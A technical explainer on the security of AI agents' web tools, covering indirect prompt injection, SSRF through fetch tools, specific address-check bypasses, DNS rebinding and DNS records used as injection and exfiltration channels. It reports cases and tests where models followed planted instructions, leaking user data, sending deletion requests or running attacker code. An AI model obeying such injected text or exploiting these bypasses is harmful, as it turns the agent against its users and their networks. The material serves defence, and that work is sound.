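# Web access tools for AI agents: the risks of fetching, scraping and previewing untrusted URLs

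## What web access tools do and where the risks arise

A language model on its own turns text into more text. It has no network connection, and its information about the web ends where its training data end. Developers get around these limits by giving models tools, which are programs that run on some computer when a model calls them by name and return their output to the model as text. An agent is a model that calls tools and reads their results in a loop until it has finished a task.

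Web access tools connect an agent to the internet, so it can check this morning's news, compare prices across forty shops or read the manual for a program released last week. Each call also matters for security because it sends a network request from a machine that an outsider does not control and brings back text that the outsider may have written.

### Five kinds of tool

Developers usually ship these tools in bundles. Socket's *web-tools-mcp* page, in its software package directory, lists ten tools, and pyfetcher's *MCP Server* documentation lists sixteen. Most of these tools fall into five kinds.

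| Tool | What goes in | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | A URL | The main content of the page as plain text or Markdown (a light text format), often without menus and adverts |
| Scrape | A URL and, usually, patterns that pick out parts of the page | The matching fields, links, tables or forms |
| Feed reader | The URL of an RSS or Atom feed, an XML file that lists a site's new items | The items as structured data |
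| DNS lookup | A domain name | The domain's public records: network addresses, mail servers, free-text notes |
| Link preview, or unfurling | A URL | A title, description, image, site name and icon |

All five tools can give the model text that a stranger wrote. Even a DNS lookup, which never contacts the website, can do this, because the domain's owner writes its records and a TXT record can hold almost any text. The site's owner also writes the description in a link preview, which is meant for machines to read.

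### The agent loop, the context window and MCP

The model does not access the network itself. A surrounding program sends it a list of the available tools, with a description of each and the inputs it takes. When the task calls for a web page, the model outputs a tool call, which is the tool's name plus its arguments in a fixed format. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers programmers a fetch tool. A call to it consists of the name "web_fetch" and a URL, and the result contains the URL, the page's title and text, and the time of retrieval. The surrounding program adds this result to the conversation and runs the model again, and the model outputs either another call or an answer. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the alternative without this loop, in which the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one by one.

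A model can consider only what fits in its context window at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are fragments of a few characters each. Anthropic estimates that an average web page of 10 kilobytes takes up about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form about 125,000. The window holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the fetched page in a single sequence. Labels mark the source of each part, but a model learns to respect them only through training, and nothing in the window itself stops it from acting on the wrong part. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on its source.

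Many of these tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The application contains a client, which asks the server for its list of tools, shows that list to the model, and passes the model's calls on to the server. In July 2026 Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software libraries. (Download counts include automated installations, so the number of developers is far smaller.)

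The Model Context Protocol leaves much of the safety to application developers. Under its current specification, *Tools* (2026), a human "should" always be able to deny a call, and clients "should" show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, to prevent data leaks. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason. Servers "must" sanitise what their tools return, but this does little against hostile text in ordinary English, because such text is valid page content.

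### One request, step by step

Suppose a user pastes a link into an assistant and types "summarise this page". The following happens, usually within a few seconds.

1. The model picks a URL. Here the user supplied it, but on a longer task it may come from a search result or from a page the agent read earlier. An attacker who influences the choice can aim the tool at an internal machine, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF), or can get private data written into the URL.

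2. The tool resolves the name, which means asking the domain name system for the numerical address behind it. Whoever owns the domain decides the answer, and can give an internal address or switch addresses between the tool's safety check and its connection. The developer of the feed reader in PyPI's *feed-mcp* entry guards against the switch by connecting only to the very address that passed the check.

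3. The tool connects and sends its request. The request arrives with the network position of the machine that sent it, so it can get into places closed to the attacker.

4. The server may answer with a redirect, an instruction to go to a different URL, and most software follows it automatically. A check on the first URL offers no protection if the tool does not repeat it on the second. Miggo's *CVE-2025-65513*, an entry on a known software flaw, describes a fetch tool with exactly this gap.

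5. The response arrives. It may be too large, of the wrong type or incomplete, and the server may also have prepared a special version for agents. Willison (2026) recounts an attack whose page appeared only to visitors that identified themselves as "Claude-User", the name in the requests of Anthropic's fetch tool.

6. The tool converts the response to text. Conversion can lose a table or a qualification that the summary needed, and it can keep text that the page's design hides from human readers.

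7. The surrounding program places the text in the context window. From this moment a sentence by the page's author sits beside the user's request, and the model may treat it as part of that request.

8. The agent takes its next action. In the ordinary case it writes the summary, but if it has followed an instruction from the page, it may instead call any other tool it has.

The first four steps are familiar problems in web security, and the defences against them are ordinary code that gives the same result for the same input. From the seventh step on, the outcome depends on how a model interprets prose.

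### Who sends the request

How dangerous a call is depends on the computer that makes it. A tool on the user's laptop can reach whatever the laptop can reach, which may include the home router's settings page, an unfinished program under test and, over a company connection, the internal network. The GitHub instructions for MCP's reference fetch server include a warning that it can access local and internal addresses. Tools that drive a real browser add to the risk. In a draft on MCP security, Mohiuddin relays public reports that an attacker could use one such tool to reach internal services and sites where the user is already logged in, because these servers may run with access to the user's browser profile.

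A developer's server has different valuable systems within reach, including databases, administration pages and, on rented cloud machines, the metadata service, an internal address that can provide credentials. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-80347*, an advisory on a tool with a faulty address check, explains that the fetch target is a tool argument, so anyone who can influence what the model requests can read the internal responses.

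When the model's provider runs the request, as Anthropic does with its fetch tool, the request starts in the provider's network. It normally can't reach the user's router or the developer's databases, but the provider has to protect its own internal machines. Running the request this way does not protect private data already in the conversation, and Anthropic warns against enabling the tool where Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data. The fourth possibility is that a messaging app requests the link to show a preview. The app does this from its own servers or from someone's phone, often before anyone clicks the link.

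A tool installed on a user's computer may send its requests from another machine. The installation line for web-tools-mcp launches a program on the user's computer, but according to Socket's listing, that program calls an online service at its developer's address unless the user hosts a copy. Page requests then come from the developer's machine, and the developer's service receives every URL the agent asks for.

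### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in outside content that a model will read and may follow as if its user had given them. The term comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was a user trying to talk a chatbot out of its rules. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves documents, an attacker doesn't need access to it and can instead leave text where it is likely to look, such as on a web page pushed up the search rankings. They tested the idea on code-completion engines, applications they had built themselves and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. In the sidebar of Microsoft's browser, Bing Chat could read the page the user had open, and instructions on that page affected the model even when the user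 couldn't see them. A short injection could also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The products they tested are long out of date, but their comparison of processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program still applies to models with tools.

Willison coined "prompt injection", the older part of the term, by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending commands and data through separate channels, but a language model receives both through one channel.

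Security engineers would call this situation a case of the confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that a less privileged party steers into misusing it. In their web security survey *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) put prompt injection in one class with confused-deputy attacks and argue that models act as go-betweens for old web flaws. A fetch call can involve two such deputies. An attacker who chooses the URL can exploit the tool's position in a network, and one who writes the page can exploit the agent's access to the user's files, accounts and other tools. Even flawless address checks in the fetch tool don't protect the agent, because a hostile page can come from a public website.

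MCP can add a third. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, notes that the protocol does not inherently tell a server which user is behind a request, so a server with broad privileges may act without knowing on whose behalf. (MCP's own security guidance uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for attacks on servers that pass requests on to other services.)

### The lethal trifecta

Injected instructions do the most damage when an agent has what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, retrieve the private data and send it to the attacker. Willison thinks the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three, because a determined attacker can still get past a filter that catches 95% of attacks.

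A fetch tool supplies two of the three elements by itself. Reading a page exposes the model to untrusted content, and requesting a page sends information out, since the receiving server sees the full URL, which can contain personal details such as a surname. The third element is private data, and most useful assistants have some. Ayush Paul demonstrated all three on Claude's chat application in 2026, in the attack that Willison recounts. The application held memories of the user's past conversations, and the same fetch tool read Paul's page and sent him the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the weakness internally, has since closed it.

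MCP users can easily and accidentally give an agent access to untrusted content, private data and a way to send that data out, because they mix servers from different sources and nobody reviews the whole set. Sometimes a single server provides all three. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file. It could also open private repositories and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

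The trifecta tests only for the risk of data theft, and an agent without all three elements is still open to other attacks. A page can distort the summary the user asked for, or get an agent with command-line access to run an attacker's code. Sources disagree about how often such attacks succeed against current models. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in the automatic mode of Claude Code, its programming agent. He wanted more independent confirmation before believing the result. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then got one of those models, in the same mode, to run his code in 60% to 80% of attempts, starting from a request to summarise a web page. He ran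 three variants five times each, so the rate is rough. It is still hard to reconcile with zero in 720, unless the commissioned scenarios were easier to resist than those a motivated attacker would devise.

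## Which addresses a fetch tool may contact

Many programs inside a company accept requests without a password. Their operators rely on a firewall to block outside connections, or set the programs to accept connections only from the computer they run on. The programs treat every request as legitimate because, in theory, only trusted machines can send one.

A fetch tool runs on one of those trusted machines, so an outsider who chooses its URL can get a request past the firewall and often see the reply. This attack, called server-side request forgery, is older than agents. Websites that imported pictures from addresses typed in by visitors could also be vulnerable to it.

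### What lies within reach

A fetch tool's nearest target is the machine it runs on, which any program there can contact at 127.0.0.1, the loopback address (or "localhost"). GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026), an advisory on auth-fetch-mcp, which fetches pages behind a login, says the tool could read, for example, two common data stores and internal administration pages at this address. The tool could also reach private networks, whose addresses begin with 10, 192.168, or 172.16 through 172.31. It could try these addresses one after another and return any pages it found.

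On rented cloud machines, the most valuable target is usually the metadata service. Programs on these machines often need permission to use the company's storage or databases. The cloud provider runs a small web service at 169.254.169.254 that gives them temporary credentials, so nobody has to save a password on the disk. With the first version of Amazon's service, IMDSv1, a plain web request is enough to get the credentials. The second version, IMDSv2, requires the program to get a token with a different type of request and then send it in a header. A tool that can only fetch a URL cannot do this.

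The Hacker News' *Chainlit AI Framework Flaws Enable Data Theft via File Read and SSRF* (2026) describes flaws in Chainlit, a popular framework for building chatbots. Researchers at Zafran Security found that an attacker could make a Chainlit server request internal addresses and store the replies. On an AWS machine with IMDSv1 enabled, those addresses included the metadata service, which the attacker could use to get into the rest of the cloud account. Switching to IMDSv2 blocks that route but doesn't protect other internal addresses, such as databases and administration pages.

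### When a model picks the URL

An attacker who wants to exploit SSRF in an ordinary web application has to find an input that accepts a URL. With an agent, the attacker can put the address in any text the model will read, and the model may copy it into a tool call. The wording of a tool's description can make this easier. The description of auth-fetch-mcp included an instruction that models "MUST" use it instead of an ordinary fetch tool for pages that require a login. GitLab warns that injected text about a private page could therefore easily trigger a call.

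In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) measured how readily different models comply with such requests. They built TicketOracle, a concert website with an AI assistant whose only tool requested any URL it was given, with no checks, and returned the reply. They also ran an administration service on the same machine. It listened only on the loopback address and could list users' phone numbers or delete accounts.

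In four of the five scenarios, the attacker typed into the chat, for example posing as maintenance staff. The aims were to find open ports (numbered entry points for programs), read the user records, delete something, and trigger an action that returned an empty reply, so that only the server's log recorded it. In the fifth, the attacker planted an instruction in a concert review, and an ordinary user then asked about the concert. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran each scenario ten times per model in April 2026. They also tested a version of the assistant whose standing instructions listed the permitted URLs and told the model to refuse all others.

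| Model | Port probe | Read records | Delete | Empty reply | Planted review | Planted review, URL list in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
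| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Successful attacks out of ten.*

GPT-oss never handed over the user records, but it sent the deletion request to the same loopback service all ten times. Checking the address would have blocked either request.

The list of permitted URLs in the prompt stopped every typed attack on all seven models. It didn't stop the planted review on Llama, because the review now contained a claim that the list had been extended to include the administration page. Llama's score rose from six to ten, but the attack text changed along with the prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that the list made things worse. The planted review's success shows that a list kept in the context window is weak, because other text there can appear to amend it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application build the URL from a validated event name, so that the model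 never supplies an address.

These scores are rough. All ten attempts took place in a single conversation, where the model could see the earlier ones, so a score of ten or zero is closer to one observation than to ten. Except in the empty-reply scenario, an attack counted as successful only if the model both fetched the page and repeated the data in its answer, so a model that only fetched the page would score as resistant. The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are encouraging, but Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did not try to refine their prompts against the models that refused. In the planted-review scenario, the stolen data went to the ordinary user, so an attacker would still have needed a way to retrieve it.

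### The check, step by step

A general-purpose fetch tool has to accept almost any public address, so it can't build its URLs from a list of concerts. It also has to refuse all other addresses, which takes the following steps in ordinary code.

```
repeat at most 5 times:
    parse the URL once
    stop unless the scheme is http or https
    look up every IPv4 and IPv6 address of the host
    stop if there are none, or if any is not public
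    connect to one of the addresses just checked
    if the reply is a redirect, take its URL and start again
    otherwise return the reply
stop
```

The scheme is the part of a URL before the first colon. Unless schemes are restricted, some tools can be made to read from the disk by a URL that begins with "file:", and checks on network addresses don't prevent this because the read doesn't use the network. MarkItDown, Microsoft's document converter, has an MCP server that accepts both web and file addresses. OX Security's *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft* describes how a malicious program on the same computer could use that server to read any file it had permission to access.

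Parsing the URL once means that the check and the connection use the same reading of it. In kazuph's mcp-fetch, they used different readings. URLs put IPv6 addresses in square brackets to separate them from the port number. According to INCIBE, the tool's guard left the brackets on when it passed the address to a function that recognises IP addresses. The function didn't recognise it, so the guard skipped its test for private addresses and tried to look the string up as a domain name. The lookup returned no addresses, so the guard found nothing wrong and reported the URL as safe. The HTTP client then removed the brackets and connected to the internal machine. To prevent this, the steps above also stop when a lookup returns nothing.

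A tool that only compares the text of the URL with a list of forbidden addresses will miss a domain name that points to one of them. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-65512* (2025) records this bypass in markdownify-mcp, a converter that already had a filter for private addresses. The tool has to look up the domain name and check every IPv4 and IPv6 address returned, because the client may connect to any of them.

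The tool then has to decide which of those addresses are public. In the table below, the number after the slash is how many leading bits are fixed, so 10.0.0.0/8 covers every address whose first number is 10.

| Range | What it contains |
|---|---|
| 127.0.0.0/8, ::1 | The machine itself |
| 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16, fc00::/7 | Private networks |
| 169.254.0.0/16, fe80::/10 | Link-local addresses, including the usual metadata service |
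| ::ffff:0:0/96 | IPv4 addresses written in IPv6 form |
| 2002::/16, 64:ff9b::/96, 64:ff9b:1::/48 | IPv6 addresses with an IPv4 address inside, which some networks unpack and forward |
| fec0::/10 | An older private range, now withdrawn |

Developers often forget the address ranges in the last two rows. The MCP Registry, which GCVE (2026) compares to an app store for MCP servers, fetches a key file from a publisher's domain to verify who owns it. Its blocklist relied entirely on the address tests in Go's standard library. Corgea's *CVE-2026-44430* lists the ranges those tests missed, which are the ones in the last two rows. An attacker could exploit the flaw without logging in, but only on machines whose network forwards such addresses. The registry's developers fixed it in version 1.7.7 by adding the missing ranges. GitLab points to the same class of flaw in another project, n8n-mcp. Because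 a blocklist misses any IPv6 range its author doesn't know about, it is safer to extract any IPv4 address embedded in an IPv6 one, test that too, and refuse everything that isn't ordinary public address space.

Next, the tool has to connect to the address it has just checked, because a second lookup would leave room for a switch of addresses, known as DNS rebinding. (The request still has to carry the original name, because the server uses it to choose the site and the client uses it to check the certificate.)

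The last step repeats the check at each redirect, since a public URL can redirect to 169.254.169.254. Refusing all redirects would be simpler but would block many ordinary sites, including those that use them only to move visitors from http to https. Repeating the check usually adds only one name lookup per redirect.

### The auth-fetch-mcp bypass

By the time the advisory on auth-fetch-mcp appeared in May 2026, the tool's developer had released version 3.0.1, which added a check meant to block requests to private and loopback addresses. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026), dated 1 July, describes a way to bypass that check.

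An IPv4 address consists of four bytes, which people write as decimal numbers separated by dots. IPv6 has a reserved form for such an address, which puts the prefix ::ffff: before the four bytes. The loopback address can therefore appear in a URL as [::ffff:127.0.0.1], and the developer had anticipated this. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49857* explains that the guard removed the prefix and passed the rest to a function that recognises IPv4 addresses. If the function had received "127.0.0.1", it would have recognised it, and the guard would have refused the request.

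But before the guard ran, the URL parser in Node.js, the system that runs the tool, had rewritten the address in standard IPv6 notation, which uses hexadecimal numbers in groups of two bytes. The bytes 127, 0, 0 and 1 become 7f, 00, 00 and 01, which makes 7f00:0001, or 7f00:1 without the leading zeros. After cutting off the prefix, the guard therefore passed "7f00:1" to the function instead of "127.0.0.1". The function did not flag it because it is not an IPv4 address in dotted form, so the guard let the URL through and the tool connected to the machine it was running on.

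The parser's output was correct, since both spellings stand for the same 16 bytes. A guard that compared bytes instead of text would have treated them the same. A test that passed the dotted spelling directly to the guard's function would have passed despite the bug, so a useful test has to start with a complete URL and run it through the real parser.

OSV's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026) gives the bypass 7.4 on the ten-point CVSS severity scale, against 8.2 for the original flaw. The bypass scores lower partly because it is rated as requiring action by a user and the original flaw is not, although an attacker could trigger both through the same tool. The scale predates agents, and scorers have no settled way to treat a model that makes the request on its own after reading a page.

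### Why a browser needs more than one check

A simple fetch tool sends one request, plus any redirects. An automated browser also requests everything the page refers to, including scripts, images, style sheets and frames, which show a second page inside the first. Scripts can send further requests for as long as the page stays open. The page's author chooses these additional requests, perhaps a hundred of them, and a developer who checks only the URL in the tool call doesn't check any of them.

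Browsers normally stop a script from one site from reading another site's replies unless the second site allows it. But the browser may still send the request, which is enough for an action such as TicketOracle's deletion, and this rule doesn't cover WebSockets, which are lasting two-way connections. An automation tool can also read text from all frames on a page, so an internal page in a hidden frame could end up in the context window.

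Microsoft (2026) demonstrated an attack it calls AutoJack on AutoGen Studio, its open-source program for building prototype agents. A browsing agent opened an untrusted page, and the page's content connected through a WebSocket to an MCP service on the same machine. That service could start programs, so the page could run any program on the computer. Even a perfect check of the page's URL would not have stopped the attack, because the page was on the public web.

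The check therefore has to happen at a point that all of the browser's traffic passes through. A developer can send the traffic through a proxy, a separate program that makes the connections and applies the address rules to each one. Alternatively, the developer can run the browser on a machine with no network route to internal systems.

### The same flaw in many servers

Fixes to address checks often fail on the first attempt. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package, versions &lt;1.1.0* (2025) lists versions of zcaceres's fetch server before 1.1.0 as affected by CVE-2025-65513, which Miggo describes as a way to bypass the tool's check for private addresses. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) reported another SSRF flaw in the same project, in the functions that validate URLs and addresses, starting with version 1.1.0. A single scorer rated it 9.2. OffSeq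 had no record of attacks when it published the entry, on the day of disclosure. The developer has fixed this flaw in version 1.2.0. OffSeq still listed no fixed version in late November 2026 for the bracket flaw in kazuph's mcp-fetch, which VulnCheck's *mcp-fetch through 1.6.3 Server-Side Request Forgery via Unstripped IPv6 Literal Brackets* rates at 8.7.

Large organisations make the mistake too. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes five cases found by the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases checked neither redirects nor target addresses. A documentation server in JPMorgan's open-source repository had two tools that fetched content. One checked domains against an allowlist, but the other fetched any URL. JPMorgan had copied the server from an Amazon project that never fetched URLs supplied by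 the caller, so somebody added the flaw while adapting it.

In May, Mohiuddin predicted that teams sharing no code would keep producing this flaw, and he now considers the prediction confirmed. The five cases support him, but he was looking for the flaw, and the number of servers he found without it would be just as informative. Google's public advisory backs up the Google case and credits him, while Stanciuc's account of the JPMorgan and Weaviate cases relies on what Mohiuddin wrote.

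Some tools do not enforce the limits given in their descriptions. Microsoft's public documentation server described its input as the URL of a Microsoft documentation page, but Tenable found that it would fetch any URL for anyone, without a login. The flaw can also be in the MCP client rather than in a tool. When a client connects to a server that requires a login, the server's reply includes a URL where the client can find out how to log in. felixbillieres shows that software kits for building MCP clients fetched that URL without checking where it pointed, so a malicious server could supply the address of the metadata service. The attack only requires the user to connect to the malicious server, and works without tricking a model.

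An internal request can also be the first step in a more serious attack. In mcp-atlassian, which gives agents access to a company's Atlassian workspace, researchers combined SSRF with a flaw that let them write files anywhere. According to Bishop Fox, anyone on the same network could use the two flaws to run code on a developer's machine.

### How many servers are affected

BlueRock, which sells security for AI agents, reported in January 2026 that MarkItDown's MCP server would request any address given to it. BlueRock used the server to obtain cloud credentials from an Amazon machine with IMDSv1. The most quoted figure comes from its analysis of more than 7,000 MCP servers, which found over 36.7% "likely exposed" to similar flaws, as The Hacker News reports.

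A server that is "likely exposed" is not necessarily exploitable. An unofficial copy of an MCP Trust Registry page gives the same percentage for more than 7,500 servers and attributes it to "code-level evaluations", but calls the servers "vulnerable" without the "likely". If this is BlueRock's scan, as seems likely from the matching percentage, the analysts searched source code for a pattern and did not attack running servers. Whether such a server leaks anything depends on where its owner runs it. A laptop with no local services may have little to steal.

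Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates that only 3.1% to 8.6% of the more than 19,000 MCP server repositories it covers contain exploitable vulnerabilities of any kind. The two studies use different samples and definitions, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Many of the 19,000 are probably small experiments that fetch nothing. Still, the 36.7% is best read as the share of servers whose code appears to lack a limit on what it fetches, and the share that an attacker could exploit is probably much smaller.

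In a statement quoted in Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways*, Microsoft said the MarkItDown flaw creates no significant risk, because a user would have to deliberately use the feature in a way it wasn't designed for. This is fair when someone runs the converter on their own computer and types in the addresses. But when an agent enters the address, a page can supply it without the user doing anything unusual.

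### What the standards require

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026, also listed under Mohiuddin) gives the most specific written requirements. Servers must check the address behind a URL at the moment of connection. They should block private, loopback and link-local ranges, and should not follow redirects by default. If they do follow one, the new address must pass the same check. The operating system or container should also restrict the server process's network access, in case the tool's own check fails.

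Syed's document is a non-binding Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. The task force's records list it as an individual submission with no place in the publication process, and it expires on 3 December 2026 unless he renews it. Its advice is sound and consistent with the lessons from the flaws above. However, it doesn't list the IPv6 ranges that contain embedded IPv4 addresses, so a developer who followed its list exactly could still repeat the auth-fetch-mcp mistake.

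Syed also claims that the MCP specification contains no binding security requirements. This goes too far, since the specification's page on tools obliges servers to sanitise what they return. But sanitising a result comes too late for SSRF, where the request itself can do the damage. The revision of 28 July 2026 did not take this work off developers' hands. Meiri, a researcher at the security company Akamai, wrote shortly before its release that it would leave the building of critical security boundaries entirely to them. (Akamai sells products for that job.)

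### Users who need internal addresses

Some people install a fetch tool to read internal pages. A web developer may want an agent to look at an unfinished site on their laptop, and an office worker may want a summary of the company wiki. If a tool refuses every private address, these users will turn the check off or choose a tool without one, and will be less protected than before.

The usual solution is to keep the refusal as the default and let the operator add exceptions for single hosts. An exception for port 3000 on the loopback address lets the agent see the unfinished site, while the database on port 6379 stays blocked. Google fixed its database toolbox in a similar way, by adding configurable lists of allowed and blocked address ranges. The fix for mcp-atlassian was a list of permitted domains.

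Exceptions for internal hosts belong in a settings file that the agent can't edit. TicketOracle showed the risk of putting them in the prompt. A redirect from a permitted host to another internal one still has to pass the full check, and the metadata service should stay blocked in every case, because no one needs an agent to read it.

An exception reopens the risk for the host it names. Once the agent may read the wiki, anyone whose web page manages to steer the agent can read it too. The host then needs its own protection, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that administration pages require a proper login instead of accepting every request from a trusted network. Hosts that change data in response to a simple page request are poor candidates for an exception. TicketOracle's administration service, for example, deleted accounts in response to such a request.

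## Domain name lookups as a weak point and a channel

The address check depends on a domain name lookup, and the domain's owner controls the answer. An attacker who owns a domain can change that answer at any time, put text in it, and see every name under the domain that a tool looks up.

### How a name becomes an address

A program that needs the address of www.example.com sends a query to a resolver, which is usually a server on the company's network or at the cloud or internet provider. If the resolver has no stored answer, it works through the name from right to left. A root server refers it to the servers for .com, which refer it to the authoritative servers for example.com. One of these returns the address. The domain's owner runs the authoritative servers or pays a company to run them.

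Every answer includes a time-to-live (TTL), the number of seconds the resolver may reuse that answer. An owner might choose an hour for a stable site and a minute for one whose address may have to change quickly. A TTL of zero means the resolver should not store the answer.

### DNS rebinding on a timeline

Many guards look up the host, check that its address is public and pass the URL to an ordinary HTTP client, which looks up the host again. DNS rebinding exploits the gap between the two lookups. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a domain that passes validation and then points to the metadata service. The times below are invented, but realistic for a fast network.

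| Time | Fetch tool | Attacker's name server |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | The guard looks up the host | Gives a public address with a TTL of zero |
| 0.03 s | The guard approves the URL | |
| 0.04 s | The HTTP client looks up the same host | Gives 169.254.169.254 |
| 0.07 s | The client connects to the metadata service | |

Some resolvers store every answer for a minimum time, whatever its TTL. This makes the attack harder, but a stored answer can still expire between the check and the connection. HTTPS also helps, because an internal machine can't present a valid certificate for the attacker's domain and the client disconnects before sending its request. However, an attacker who chooses the URL can avoid the certificate check by using plain HTTP.

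An attacker needs rebinding only when a tool has a check to evade. Syed cites three public reports about a fetch server in MCP's own repository that passed URLs on without checking the address. An attacker could give such a server an internal address directly. Syed's scanner, mcp-safeguard, tests for SSRF with a harmless external request, a redirect to a restricted address and a direct request to the metadata service. None of these tests changes a DNS record, so a server could pass all three and still be open to rebinding. Testing for rebinding requires a name server that gives two different answers for the same domain.

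### Connecting to the address that passed the check

The fix is for the tool to resolve the name once, check the resulting address and make the client connect to that same address, which is called pinning. Many HTTP libraries let a developer replace the routine that looks up names or opens connections, and the check belongs there. *MCP-38* recommends also pinning the certificate, so that the client accepts only one it already knows. This can work for a client that always contacts the same MCP server, but not for a general fetch tool, which visits sites it has never contacted before.

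Address pinning has no effect if the tool sends its requests through a proxy that does its own lookups. The tool gives the proxy a domain name, and the proxy may get a different address from the one the tool checked. The proxy therefore has to check the address itself.

HTTP clients keep connections open for later requests to the same host, and a reused connection is safe if its address passed the check. When an idle connection closes, however, the client may silently look up the host again and open a new one. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) mentions that a client can end up at an internal address when it reconnects. A check inside the connection routine covers reconnections, which a check that runs only before the first request would miss. The tool also shouldn't share open connections with parts of the program that may contact internal hosts.

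Automated browsers are the hardest case because they do their own lookups for everything a page loads, and a page can stay open long enough for its domain's record to change. Browsers also tell sites apart by name rather than numerical address, so once the record points to an internal machine, a script on the attacker's page can contact its own domain and read that machine's reply. Pinning the first URL doesn't prevent this, so the browser's traffic needs a proxy that resolves and checks every name.

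An attacker can use the same method to reach an MCP server on a user's laptop through the user's everyday browser. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* records that MCP's TypeScript software kit shipped without rebinding protection enabled, a flaw listed as CVE-2025-66414. Version 1.24.0 enabled the protection. A local server can protect itself by checking the Host header, which contains the domain name the browser requested. After rebinding, that name is still the attacker's domain.

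### DNS records as untrusted text

An agent that investigates undelivered mail or checks who owns a domain may need a DNS lookup tool. The tool's output is as untrusted as a web page, because the domain's owner writes the TXT records and chooses the names of mail servers and aliases. In a reverse lookup, which finds the name for an IP address, whoever controls the address block chooses the name.

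DomainTools' *Malware in DNS* (2025) reports that researchers searched stored copies of real DNS records and found a program file split across several hundred subdomains. Other TXT records contained commands for fetching further malware. Digital Watch's *Hackers hide malware using DNS TXT records* says researchers also found text designed to manipulate AI systems. DomainSure points out that finding such text does not show that anyone compromised a chatbot with it.

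An agent can cause damage through a DNS record it never reads. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) demonstrates this with a coding agent that followed a project's setup instructions. A setup script then ran the contents of a TXT record as a command. The command was not in the project's files, so reviewing them would not have revealed it.

Several checks on a lookup tool's output follow from this:

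- The tool returns separate fields for each record type and leaves out TXT records unless the task needs them.
- An address field must parse as an address, and a host name may contain only the usual letters, digits, hyphens, underscores and dots.
- For a known kind of TXT record, such as a list of permitted mail senders, ordinary code extracts the expected values and drops the rest.
- Any remaining free text has a length limit and a label that marks it as untrusted.
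- No program executes the output, and any address in it still has to pass the full check before a fetch.

Leaving out TXT records has a drawback because they have legitimate uses. Splunk's *Machine Learning in Security* lists email verification, spam prevention and proof of domain ownership among these uses.

Labelling untrusted text helps protect a model, but combining labels with a strict output format helps more. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) planted instructions in synthetic security logs, in fields that an attacker can write to, including DNS queries. They then had gpt-4o-mini, an old and small model, classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. On average, 26.6% of the attacks succeeded without defences. This fell to 17.3% when tags and a warning marked the fields as untrusted, and to 11.8% when the model's output also had to fit a fixed form.

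These averages combine very different results, because two of the four kinds of attack almost never worked. A fake end-of-log marker spoiled 96% of summaries without defences, 75% with the labels and 38% with the fixed form. Pandey and Bhujang tested only one model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Still, a tool that passes on only parsed values gives an attacker much less room for such text.

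### How a lookup sends data out

A domain name lookup sends information out even if no web request follows. The resolver sends the queried name to the domain's authoritative server, whose owner can record it. If an agent looks up a name that begins with a password and ends with the attacker's domain, the attacker receives the password. The resolver can't answer from its cache because nobody has asked for that exact name before.

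A fetch tool's guard can leak data in the same way. It has to look up a host before it can check the address, so the lookup has already sent the name out by the time the guard refuses the connection. A tool with an allowlist should therefore check the name against the list before the lookup.

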